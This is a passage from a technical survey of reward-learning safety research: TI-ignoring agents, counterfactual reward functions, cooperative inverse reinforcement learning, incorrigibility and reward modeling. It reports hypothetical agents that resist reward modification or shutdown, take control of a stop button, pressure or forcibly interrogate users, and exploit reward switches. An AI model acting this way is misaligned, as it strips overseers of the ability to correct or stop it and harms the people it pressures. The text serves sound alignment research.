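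An earlier paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), calls the two types "realistic" and "ignorant". According to the paper, the main risk with realistic agents is that they resist modification, and with ignorant agents that they may damage themselves because they don't foresee how a change to themselves will affect their behavior. Everitt and Hutter say the choice depends on whether it is more important for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change the reward function is clearly more important for an agent that is still learning what people want.

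### Three assumptions

Everitt and Hutter's results depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

- **It is private.** The function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might gain by changing it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **It is uninformative.** The function carries no information about how the state of the world will change. Otherwise, the agent might tamper with it just to see how the user reacts and learn something useful from that.
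- **It is state-based.** The reward for a future moment depends on the state at that moment, not on which reward function the agent has by then. A function that gave a bonus for still being in force would break this rule.

If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, and this result needs only the first and third assumptions. Because a TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would never see its future reward functions, it can't plan to learn from them.

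Privacy is the hardest of these to guarantee when an agent works among people. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a similar difficulty with a stop button. Its agent plans in a model of the world where pressing the button has no effect, so it has no direct reason to prevent a press. But an agent rewarded for making paperclips might consider threatening people to make them help. The people in its model still believe the button works, so the agent may take control of the button first to make them more likely to give in.

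People who know they can revise an agent's reward function might likewise resist its demands more firmly. The agent could then gain by taking that power away from them, even if it ignores how a revision would change its own behavior. For the button, the paper proposes that overseers watch for such a move and press the button in time. It concludes that no technique can eliminate the remaining risk, so designers should use several safeguards at once.

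### Training agents that ignore changes

A TI-ignoring agent plans for a future that may never happen, which makes it less obvious how to train one from experience. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied a related problem, in which a supervisor or a fault replaces the agent's chosen action. They identified which learning algorithms adapt to the interference and which ignore it.

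Q-learning's updates assume that the best action will come next, so it ignores the supervisor's interference and converges on the policy that would be best if nobody interfered. Evolution strategies try out whole policies and favor those that collect the most reward, including any that get around the supervisor. Such a policy might hide from the supervisor, disable an off switch in advance, or merely look acceptable when the supervisor inspects it.

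Whether Sarsa ignores the supervisor's interference depends on how it is extended to this setting. It does if its updates use the next action that the agent's policy proposes, but if they use the action actually carried out, the agent has a reason to steer toward situations where the supervisor interferes less. Both versions learn about the policy they are following, which counts against earlier researchers' suspicion that the important difference was whether an algorithm learns about that policy or another one.

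Algorithms that ignore interference also fail to learn to avoid damaging themselves, because they ignore interference from a broken motor just as they ignore it from a supervisor. The proofs concern changes to actions, not to reward functions. Everitt and Hutter say only that the results "suggest" that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of Sarsa naturally TI-considering.

Hudson tested updates that change the goal itself, using the method that gives an agent a small bonus for accepting updates. In one gridworld, an agent earns reward for picking both ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks unripe fruit under supervision, it receives an update that makes it pick only ripe fruit from then on. Hudson wanted the agent to pick fruit as if no updates existed and to accept any update that came. The agent trained with this method came closest to doing so. Another agent, which received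 a large reward for being updated, did almost as well overall, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it and sought out supervised unripe fruit to get the update.

### Screening new experience

Most agents trained with deep learning don't have an explicit reward function to plan with. They estimate the value of actions from the rewards they observe, so tampering can change the estimates themselves. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted the idea to such agents by having them check new experience before learning from it. When an observed reward differs enough from what the agent's reward model predicts, the agent does the following:

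1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores the results with its present reward model and value estimates.
3. It keeps the experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

One test used a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for each rock from −1 to +10 but doesn't change the intended reward. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent learned to exploit the switch. The screening agent did about as well at the intended task as an agent trained directly on the intended reward. Opryshko and colleagues found the same pattern in three other gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each.

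The method needs some initial experience without tampering, to give the agent a sound basis for its judgments. For the gridworlds, this experience came from versions in which the exploit was impossible. In one gridworld, 300 steps of this initial training were enough for every run to succeed, but without it the agent behaved like an ordinary one. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after the initial training worked as well as training on the intended reward. Freezing failed where the model contained errors, so much of the protection comes from starting with a good reward model.

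Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that screening can entrench a bad initial model. An agent that has learned to value rocks would expect a correction in favor of diamonds to lower its score, so it would discard that experience just as it discards the effects of the switch. In this respect, it resembles the TI-considering agent that avoids the user.

### The function people would have chosen

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the other approach with three instructions that an agent might be given about an envelope. The first is to maximize the reward function that someone wrote and put in the envelope an hour ago. This learning process is uninfluenceable, because the agent can only find out what the function is. The second is to maximize whatever function will be in the envelope an hour from now. This is highly riggable, because the agent can write the function itself. The third is to maximize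 the function that people would have put in the envelope an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own function in the envelope, but it learns nothing about what people would have written by doing so, so this process is also uninfluenceable.

The same idea can make any reward-function learning process ρ uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy π and, for each possible environment μ, define

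*P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(hₙ | π, μ) × P(R | hₙ, ρ),*

where the sum runs over complete histories. The first factor is the probability that the default policy would produce a given history, and the second is the probability that the original process would then select R. The result depends only on the environment and the default policy, not on what the agent does. Armstrong and O'Rourke's policy counterfactual does the same for a single event.

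If the default policy for the child choosing a career is "ask the mother", the right reward function is the one the mother would name, whether or not the child asks her. The father's answer matters only as evidence about hers. If the parents always agree, the child can ask either of them. If it already knows what the mother would say, it doesn't have to ask.

Everitt and Hutter apply the construction to an agent whose user revises its reward function over time. The agent evaluates a possible plan in three steps:

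1. It predicts the states that the plan would lead to and the revisions the user would make along the way.
2. From this predicted history, it infers what the user probably intends, and from that, which reward functions the user would have given it under the default policy.
3. It scores the predicted states with those counterfactual functions.

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the default policy might be to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user sets the parameters, it can predict that this policy would have led the user to set rewards of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. It then gathers the diamond. Flipping a parameter tile would change the implemented reward function but not the one the agent uses to score its plan.

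An agent of this kind can also prepare for revisions. If it doesn't yet know whether the user would have favored rocks or diamonds, it has a reason to find out and to avoid destroying either in the meantime. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason. But the motive to find out can be harmful. Everitt and Hutter mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user, which would inform the agent better without changing what it is trying to learn.

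### Asking parents in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction with Q-learning in a small grid. Money is one square north of the child's starting position, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The child's reward function is half banker and half doctor until the first parent it reaches settles it.

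They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual agent whose default policy is to walk to the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct and ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup. The table gives the value of the best policy for each agent. The nominal value is what the standard agent expects by its own rule, and the true value is the value of the same behavior under the reward function the mother would name.

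| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best policy | Nominal value | True value | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

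In the first setup, both agents know what each parent would say. The standard agent still walks to the mother and back, because it adopts the banker reward function only when it actually hears "banker". The trip takes five moves instead of one, which reduces its reward by 0.4. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money.

In the second setup, the standard agent does not ask. If it doesn't ask, its reward function still gives the banker function a weight of ½, so it values going for the money at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Asking would leave it with the doctor function and a reward of less than 1. But the doctor function is the correct one here, so the money is worth nothing and the agent just loses 0.1 by moving.

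In the third setup, the standard agent chooses the father because he is closer. When the parents agree, which happens half the time, the agent earns 5.2 on average. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object after three moves and earns −0.3, so its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother, which lowers its nominal value, but it actually earns more than twice as much as the standard agent.

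An agent that plans with its present reward function would not ask anyone in any of the four setups. That function is an equal mix of the banker and doctor functions, under which the money is worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5, so the agent would go straight to the money. It has no use for an answer because it doesn't plan for any change in its reward function, whereas the standard agent in the second setup is trying to avoid an unwelcome answer.

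These experiments illustrate the theory rather than test whether the counterfactual agent learns what people want, because the mother's answer is correct by definition. If the father were right instead, the results of the third setup would be reversed. The agent that asks him would earn 5.2, while the agent that relies on the mother would earn 5.0 when the parents agree and −0.5 when they don't, an average of 2.25.

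### What depends on the default policy

The default policy can therefore determine whether the agent learns the right function, and a good one must elicit people's judgment without distorting it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, "go to the user and stay there" works because it leads to a correction. If the default were to stand still, the user would never correct the parameters, and the counterfactual function would still favor rocks. The same problem arises with an envelope that people would have filled only if the agent had been running.

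The agent must also work out what would have happened. Everitt and Hutter point out that it can learn this if the user's revisions come from stable causes that work the same way in the actual world and under the default policy. That is an advantage over learning the intended function directly, which requires designers to specify how feedback relates to what people want, including when the agent has tampered with it. But the condition may not hold for long. If people become more tolerant of a household robot's mistakes after living with it for a year, observing them won't necessarily show what they would say if the robot had stayed in its box.

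*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats present and counterfactual reward functions as two versions of one method. The designers pick out a part of the world that the agent should not use as a means to its ends, such as the reward function. They then score each action as if that part took a value the action could not affect. This can be its present value, the value it would reach under a default policy, or the value given by a rule about how it usually changes. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't establish the effects that this scoring requires, so the designers have to simulate the whole system or make further assumptions about cause and effect within it.

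They compared the three choices in a simulated recommender system. The protected part was the users' interests, and the default policy recommended topics at random. All three choices slowed the drift in users' interests by a similar amount with little loss of accuracy, and the default policy did slightly better than the others. But the drift continued, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat.

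Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an agent's motive to influence something makes the agent safe only if that thing is stable, meaning that unintended side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They think a reward function's code might be stable, since designers can isolate it. The feedback people give an agent is much harder to isolate from the agent's behavior.

A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction because the user would not have made it under the default policy. Suppose a cleaning robot's default policy is to stay in its dock. The robot scratches the floor, and its owner adds a penalty for scratching. If the robot had stayed in its dock, the owner would have had no reason to add the penalty, so the counterfactual reward function omits it and the robot keeps scratching. A passive default policy is most likely to exclude corrections that people make in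 response to an agent's own mistakes, which are among the most useful.

### Combining the two

Everitt and Hutter propose an agent that learns its reward function through an uninfluenceable process, such as the counterfactual one, but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. It plans as if the present learning process would stay in place, so it has no motive to stop people from replacing it. If the process causes problems, the user can replace it with one that always returns the current implemented reward function. The agent then becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent that follows each revision of the reward function.

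The cleaning robot's owner can therefore switch to the simpler process even if the counterfactual process wouldn't include the penalty, and the robot will use the penalty from the next step on. Until then, the robot still benefits from the counterfactual process, because it can prepare for likely revisions and try to find out what its owner would want.

The combination still depends on assumptions like privacy, which must now also hold for the learning process. If people behave differently because they know they can replace the process, the agent may have an incentive to interfere with their ability to replace it. The owner also has to notice the fault, and the agent has no special incentive to point it out, since it plans as if the process will never change. Everitt and Hutter present the design as a principle and leave practical algorithms and experiments to later work.

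## Treating the intended reward as a hidden fact

An agent with a counterfactual reward function pursues what people would have said they wanted if it had followed a default policy. An agent can instead pursue what people actually want, and treat everything they say and do as evidence about it. The intended reward function is then a fact that the agent doesn't know and can't change.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. The game starts with a random first state and reward parameter θ, drawn from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and observe each other's choice. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ is the human's action and aᴿ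 is the robot's. Many later papers call this an assistance game.

The robot maximizes the human's reward without taking on the human's desires. If someone makes coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want it for itself. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, because both receive less reward if the robot gets θ wrong.

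### Reducing two players to one

Planning for two players who know different things is usually very hard. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't. Imagine a coordinator who directs both players but can't see θ:

1. The coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, which lists an action for every possible θ.
2. The human looks up the action for the actual θ and takes it.
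3. The coordinator sees this action, updates its probabilities for θ and issues new instructions.

The coordinator faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for one agent who can't see the whole state. Here the full state is the pair (s, θ). Because the coordinator knows no more about θ than the robot does, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that to act optimally the robot needs only the current state and its present belief about θ, not the history behind that belief.

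The number of possible rules grows quickly. With three human actions and six values of θ, there are 3⁶ = 729 of them. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) showed that a planner doesn't need to try every rule. Each robot plan it evaluates already specifies how the robot would respond to each human action, so the planner can compute the human's best action for each θ directly. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11.

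The coordinator is only a mathematical device. Real people don't follow a plan that someone has computed for them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that coordinating two independent players remains an open problem.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The robot initially considers all values of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human acts first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

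Because the reward is linear in θ, the robot's choice depends only on *m*, the average of θ under its belief. It expects 90m from paperclips, 90(1 − m) from staples and 50 from making both. It therefore makes both when *m* is between 4/9 and 5/9.

A human who ignored the robot would make two staples if θ were below ½ and two paperclips if it were above. Making one of each is equally good only when θ is exactly ½. A robot that expects this behavior and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and ½. The average of that range is ¼, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = ½ and makes 50 of each.

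A human who knows how the robot will respond should count its output too:

| The human makes | The robot makes | Total reward | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

Making one of each is best when 51 is at least as large as both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which is when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 and 0.554. At θ = 0.49, the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each instead of two staples, but the robot's output is then worth 4.1 more.

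The robot's same three responses are still best if it knows that the human is teaching in this way. One of each then indicates a range of values centered on ½, and two staples indicate a value below 41/92, with an average of about 0.22. So even if a robot expects an expert who simply does the task well, the human can often do better by demonstrating something else. The average gain here is small, from 69 to about 69.3, because teaching matters only when the human's preferences are nearly balanced.

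### Demonstrations that teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid. A program standing in for the human steered the robot for the first half of each run, then the robot steered itself from a random starting position. The robot inferred its reward function as if it had watched an expert. In one condition, the program went straight to the best place and stayed there. In the other, it balanced its own reward against giving the robot a representative picture of the rewards, so it might visit two good places instead of one.

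They compared the two on 500 random reward functions, with either three or ten features. The teaching demonstrations led to better robot behavior and more accurate inferred rewards on all three measures. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. A robot that expected random behavior learned nothing, and one that expected perfect behavior couldn't distinguish reward functions with the same best route.

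Malik and colleagues found more elaborate signals in their cooking game. The human wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread and one of meat) or a soup (one portion of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes). The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing. Preparing bread would contribute more to the sandwich than doing nothing, but the robot couldn't infer from it which dish to make, because both recipes use bread.

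With three ingredients, the optimal pair always completed the right recipe, while a pair in which the human acted as if alone failed up to half the time. Much of this advantage depends on the human teaching the robot. In tests with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught, even if the human made some mistakes. When the human didn't teach, pairs succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was rational and 40% otherwise. A very preliminary pilot study suggested that real people teach robots in this way.

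### Why the robot gains nothing by altering its reward function

θ is set at random before the robot's first action, and every later reward depends on it. A CIRL robot in the rocks-and-diamonds grid therefore gains nothing by flipping a parameter tile, because doing so doesn't change what the user wants. In a causal influence diagram, no path leads from the robot's actions to θ. Everitt and Hutter call this approach direct learning, and it is uninfluenceable in the sense defined earlier.

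The robot can still influence the evidence. In the grid with an expert and a fool, an agent that believed whatever it heard went to the fool. Under a correct human model, the fool would give the same answer whatever the user wanted. A direct learner with that model would still expect each object to be worth 0 on average after visiting the fool, so it goes to the expert.

Everitt and Hutter's Claim 4 generalizes this result. The only instrumental goal that a direct learner may have for the data people provide is to make the data more informative about the intended reward function. The claim rests on three assumptions:

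- **The data are private.** What people tell or show the agent doesn't directly affect the state of the world.
- **The data are uninformative about how the state will change.** The intended reward function has no direct influence on the state.
- **Rewards don't depend on the data.** An answer has no value beyond what it reveals.

CIRL games often violate the privacy assumption. When the human makes two staples, the action gives the robot evidence about θ, but it also produces two more staples. The robot may therefore have a reason to influence people's actions because of what those actions produce, for example by getting people to do more of the work. This motive serves the intended reward as far as the robot has learned it, but Claim 4 doesn't cover it.

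The second assumption fails when people act on their wishes outside the robot's view. A user who wants diamonds in the goal area may put some there while the robot is elsewhere. The user's answers then also help the robot predict where the diamonds will be, which gives it another reason to seek those answers.

Feedback can also be part of the task. If a robot's task is to obtain a customer's consent, a "yes" is both evidence of what the customer wants and the result that earns the reward. The robot may then have a reason to pressure the customer, unless its reward function distinguishes free from forced consent.

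Even when all three assumptions hold, the robot has a motive to get information. In the office-supplies game, a robot that knew nothing about θ would make 50 of each item and earn a reward of 50. If it knew θ exactly, it would earn about 67.8 on average, so it would give up any amount of reward below 17.8 to learn θ. If the robot's candidate reward functions cover only paperclips and staples, none of them would penalize reading the human's private messages or interrogating the human by force. The robot would need candidate functions that include people's dislike of such treatment.

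A system can also learn what reward someone intends by changing their surroundings, as in the maze that Kleine Büning and colleagues used. This is harmless in a maze, but a household robot using the same method could rearrange its owner's life to see how they respond.

### Designers must supply the human model

The agent never observes θ or the intended reward, so it can't check its conclusions against them. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the agent can't learn the human model from its data and that designers must specify it. If the data are human actions, designers could assume that people behave Boltzmann-rationally. But that model doesn't describe data the agent has tampered with, because people may not act rationally when pressured or deceived.

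Suppose that either rocks are worth +1 and diamonds −1, or the reverse, with equal probability. There are two rocks and one diamond. The user names the right object 90% of the time. After hearing "rocks", the robot expects 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 per step from fetching the rocks. After hearing "diamonds", it expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 per step from fetching the diamond. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth an average of 1.2 per step.

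The robot could also pressure the user into saying "rocks" regardless of the truth. What it expects to gain depends on its human model:

- If the model includes the effect of pressure, the robot knows that the forced answer reveals nothing. It expects 0 from pressuring the user, so it asks honestly.
- If the robot ignores pressure both when predicting answers and when interpreting them, it sees no benefit in it. But if it happens to pressure the user, it will draw the wrong conclusion.
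- If the robot has learned from experience that pressure produces the answer "rocks", but still interprets answers with the designers' fixed model, it expects 1.6 from pressure and 1.2 from asking. It pressures the user.

In the last case, the learning process is riggable even though the intended reward function is a fixed fact. The agent can't change θ, but it can change its estimate of θ in a way it expects to benefit from.

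### When a robot stops deferring

With a correct model, uncertainty about θ gives the robot a reason to accept shutdown. Suppose the robot thinks a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −20, and the human knows which. Going ahead is worth −5 on average and shutting down is worth 0. If the robot lets the human decide, it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

This reason disappears if the robot is too confident. Suppose it is 99% sure that the plan is worth 10 and believes that people give the right order 90% of the time. A shutdown order then raises the probability of a bad plan only from 1% to about 8%. Continuing still has an expected value of 7.5, so the robot ignores the order. Ignoring the order is the better choice on average if the 99% was justified, but if the number came from a design error, the human can't correct it by giving the order.

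*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies how much a robot should defer to a human. In its model, the human orders an action at each step, and the robot can carry it out or do something else. The paper proves that the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that has learned what the human wants can improve on some of the orders, so strict obedience earns less reward.

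That result assumes the robot has the right model. Milli and colleagues then simulated robots that considered too many or too few features of each action. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they should have but still earned more reward than a strictly obedient robot. Robots that left out relevant features obeyed too little and sometimes earned less than the obedient robot.

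For example, a robot may be able to drive a car slowly, at medium speed or fast. If its model includes only rewards that always rise or always fall with speed, medium speed is never the single best choice. The robot will therefore ignore an order to drive at medium speed, even if the passenger has a good reason that the model leaves out.

Milli and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first is to use the reward function that makes the human's orders most probable, ignoring prior beliefs. A robot that does this obeys the first order whenever some reward function in its model would make that order best. Errors in its estimate of how reliably people choose don't change its actions. The second remedy is a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have chosen the same action after seeing that order alone. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing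 features, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this test helped robots with missing features and did no harm to the others.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous. The human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software treats both as the same action and always carries out the bad one. The robot predicts the human's choices perfectly, so it concludes that its model is correct. If the good action is shutting down, the robot may never shut down.

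Carey also gives an example with a programming error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a reversed sign makes the robot calculate +54 instead of −50. A faulty robot expects at least 2 from the risky action, so it always takes it and ignores a shutdown order, which it values at 0. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of cases and reduces the average by 2.5. The other cases yield at most 2, so the game has a negative expected value whatever the human does.

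If designers program the robot to obey every shutdown order, the human can order the safe action first and then shutdown. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route on which nobody can shut it down, it will, and the expected value is negative again. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, together with a learning system that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. Everitt and Hutter's combined design partly achieves this, because it gives the system no incentive to prevent people from replacing its learning process.

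Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, argue that robots can become uncorrectable even without a programming error. A person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side. A tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability of 20%, and it assumes that the person acts as if alone. The person wants the wide shape and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do the same half the time, so the probability of the wide shape rises only to

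*0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = ⅓.*

The robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put a block on top first, the robot would have added one at the side, with the same result. If the robot initially gives the wide shape a probability below one third, the person cannot get that shape built.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac instead have the robot interpret each action as a choice by someone who anticipates the robot's response. A person who wanted the tall shape would put the first block on top, because that move fits only the tall shape. A block at the side therefore indicates the wide shape. In the limit of a perfectly rational person, the robot becomes certain after one action, whatever it believed before. They prove that this solution is optimal in games where every goal has its own signal and giving the signal doesn't reduce the reward.

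Critics of such interpretations worry that they fail if people aren't trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects teaching is more responsive to people whether or not its model is accurate. In the block example, though, it can be right less often. If people choose as if they were alone and 20% of them want the wide shape, it builds the right shape for all of that 20% and half of the rest, or 60% overall. A robot that doesn't expect teaching always builds the tall shape and is right 80% of the time. But with the robot that expects teaching, anyone who learns the signals can get the shape they want.

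### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating that function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. They imagine an engineer who designs a robot for grass and dirt paths and never thinks about lava. The written function doesn't give lava a sensible reward, so a robot that follows it literally may drive through it.

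Their human model describes the designer. It assumes that designers tend to write functions that lead to good behavior in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights in the written function, w\* the intended weights and φ̃ the average features of the behavior that w̃ produces in training. Then

*P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\* · φ̃),*

where β measures how good the designer is at this. If the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on the behavior there. The robot therefore learns nothing about it and keeps its prior uncertainty.

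Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot avoid lava. Suppose that crossing it saves 2 units of reward, and the robot considers lava weights of +10 and −10 equally likely. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −8 for crossing and 0 for going around, and avoids the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined their method with risk-averse planning. In their gridworld tests, the robot avoided lava even when it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. The same method made a robot cautious when two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about where the target was.

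The exact calculation is difficult because the robot must compare the written function with every other function the designer could have written, and plan behavior for each one. One approximation is to let the robot follow the written function in the training environment and treat the resulting behavior as expert demonstrations. With a higher β, the robot counts that behavior as more demonstrations.

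*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers write a separate reward function for each training environment instead of a single one that works in all of them. The robot combines these functions to infer the intended one, assuming that the designer's mistakes in different environments are independent. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the intended function doesn't have to share the simple form of the written one, as long as the robot has a prior over the possible functions and can approximately update it.

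If designers write the function before the robot starts, the robot cannot influence the evidence, but it can if they revise the function after watching the robot.

### Learning while helping

In the most common alternative to an assistance game, a system first learns a reward function from people's feedback and then optimizes it. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 for combining these stages so that the agent can plan around what it has yet to learn. In the cooking game, the robot can prepare meat before it knows the recipe, then wait for the human's next action to learn the rest. As with other online learning, the disadvantage is that the agent could manipulate its teachers, so it needs a good model of the human to prevent this.

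Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of the video game Minecraft, an assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that only the person can see. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect change. Some tasks, such as digging the foundation, require little knowledge of the plan, while others, such as decorating, require a lot.

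A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this game. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lowered the reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Training it only on the reward from its own actions made it slightly more active, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it can take the actions itself.

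The AssistanceZero algorithm separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. The algorithm then searches through sequences of actions, much as a chess program does, and uses these predictions to score them. Paired with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard algorithm, and reduced the person's block changes from 200 to 158.

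Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models for the simulated person. Two of them chose actions to maximize reward, and one of these approximated the Boltzmann model. Both predicted real people's actions poorly. These two models finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real people, and assistants trained with them performed worst. The most useful models imitated recordings of five people and added some planning. The researchers could measure this because they had given the participants the plans and so knew the intended reward. This partly answers the objection that nobody can check a human model, but only for tasks where someone else sets the goal.

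They then trained AssistanceZero with one of these better human models and compared it to two assistants that resembled common language-model systems. One learned to predict people's actions, and the other also learned to imitate an expert helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's block changes | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts people's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
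| Also imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study, 16 people rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions to build with AssistanceZero than alone. The assistant learned from corrections: when someone removed a block from a wall it had built too high, it removed the other excess blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with a system trained on human ratings, because it is hard to rate the usefulness of a single action, such as a step to the left.

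They suggest training language models in the same way. One model would play a person with a hidden task, and another, which could see the task, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated person would still get a low score from the judge. In a coding task, hidden tests could replace the judge and reward the assistant for finding bugs that the person had missed. But the judge or the tests would be the implemented reward function, and an assistant could still exploit their mistakes.

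## Reward modeling and recursive reward modeling

Reward modeling relies on real people's judgments, whereas AssistanceZero trained with a simulated person. People judge examples of an agent's behavior, a neural network learns to predict their judgments, and the network's output becomes the agent's reward. Leike and colleagues proposed extending this method to tasks for which nobody can write a reward function, and eventually to tasks whose results nobody can judge without help.

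### Training the reward model and the agent together

The method repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in its environment.
2. People give feedback on samples of its behavior, for example by choosing the better of two short clips.
3. The reward model trains on all the feedback so far.
4. The agent trains with reinforcement learning on rewards from the reward model. This changes its behavior, so people have something new to judge.

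Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, built such a system for nine video games. An annotator compared pairs of 25-step clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. The reward model scored every step, and the Bradley-Terry formula converted the two clips' total scores into the probability that the annotator would choose each one. If the totals were 2 and 1, the first clip had a 73% predicted chance of being chosen. Training adjusted the network to lower the average loss, which for each comparison was the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's actual choice. In this example, the loss was 0.31 if the annotator chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second.

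The system also had demonstrations from an expert player and used up to 6,800 comparisons. It outplayed an imitation of the expert in seven games and reached superhuman scores in two. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of a person.

The annotators only had to judge outcomes, and the agent learned through reinforcement learning which joystick movements produced them. A few thousand comparisons were enough for 50 million steps of play. Keeping the reward model separate also lets designers test it on its own or pair it with a more capable agent. But even with an accurate reward model, the agent may not learn the behavior the model rewards. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap.

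### Two assumptions and an existence argument

Leike and colleagues base their proposal on two assumptions. The first is that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough. Most people learn what others want, and neural networks have learned other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs. The second is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. If so, people can train agents to do things they can't do themselves.

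Leike and colleagues assume that judging a result is easier than producing it, but they point out that this fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can take as much work as finding it. They expect the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

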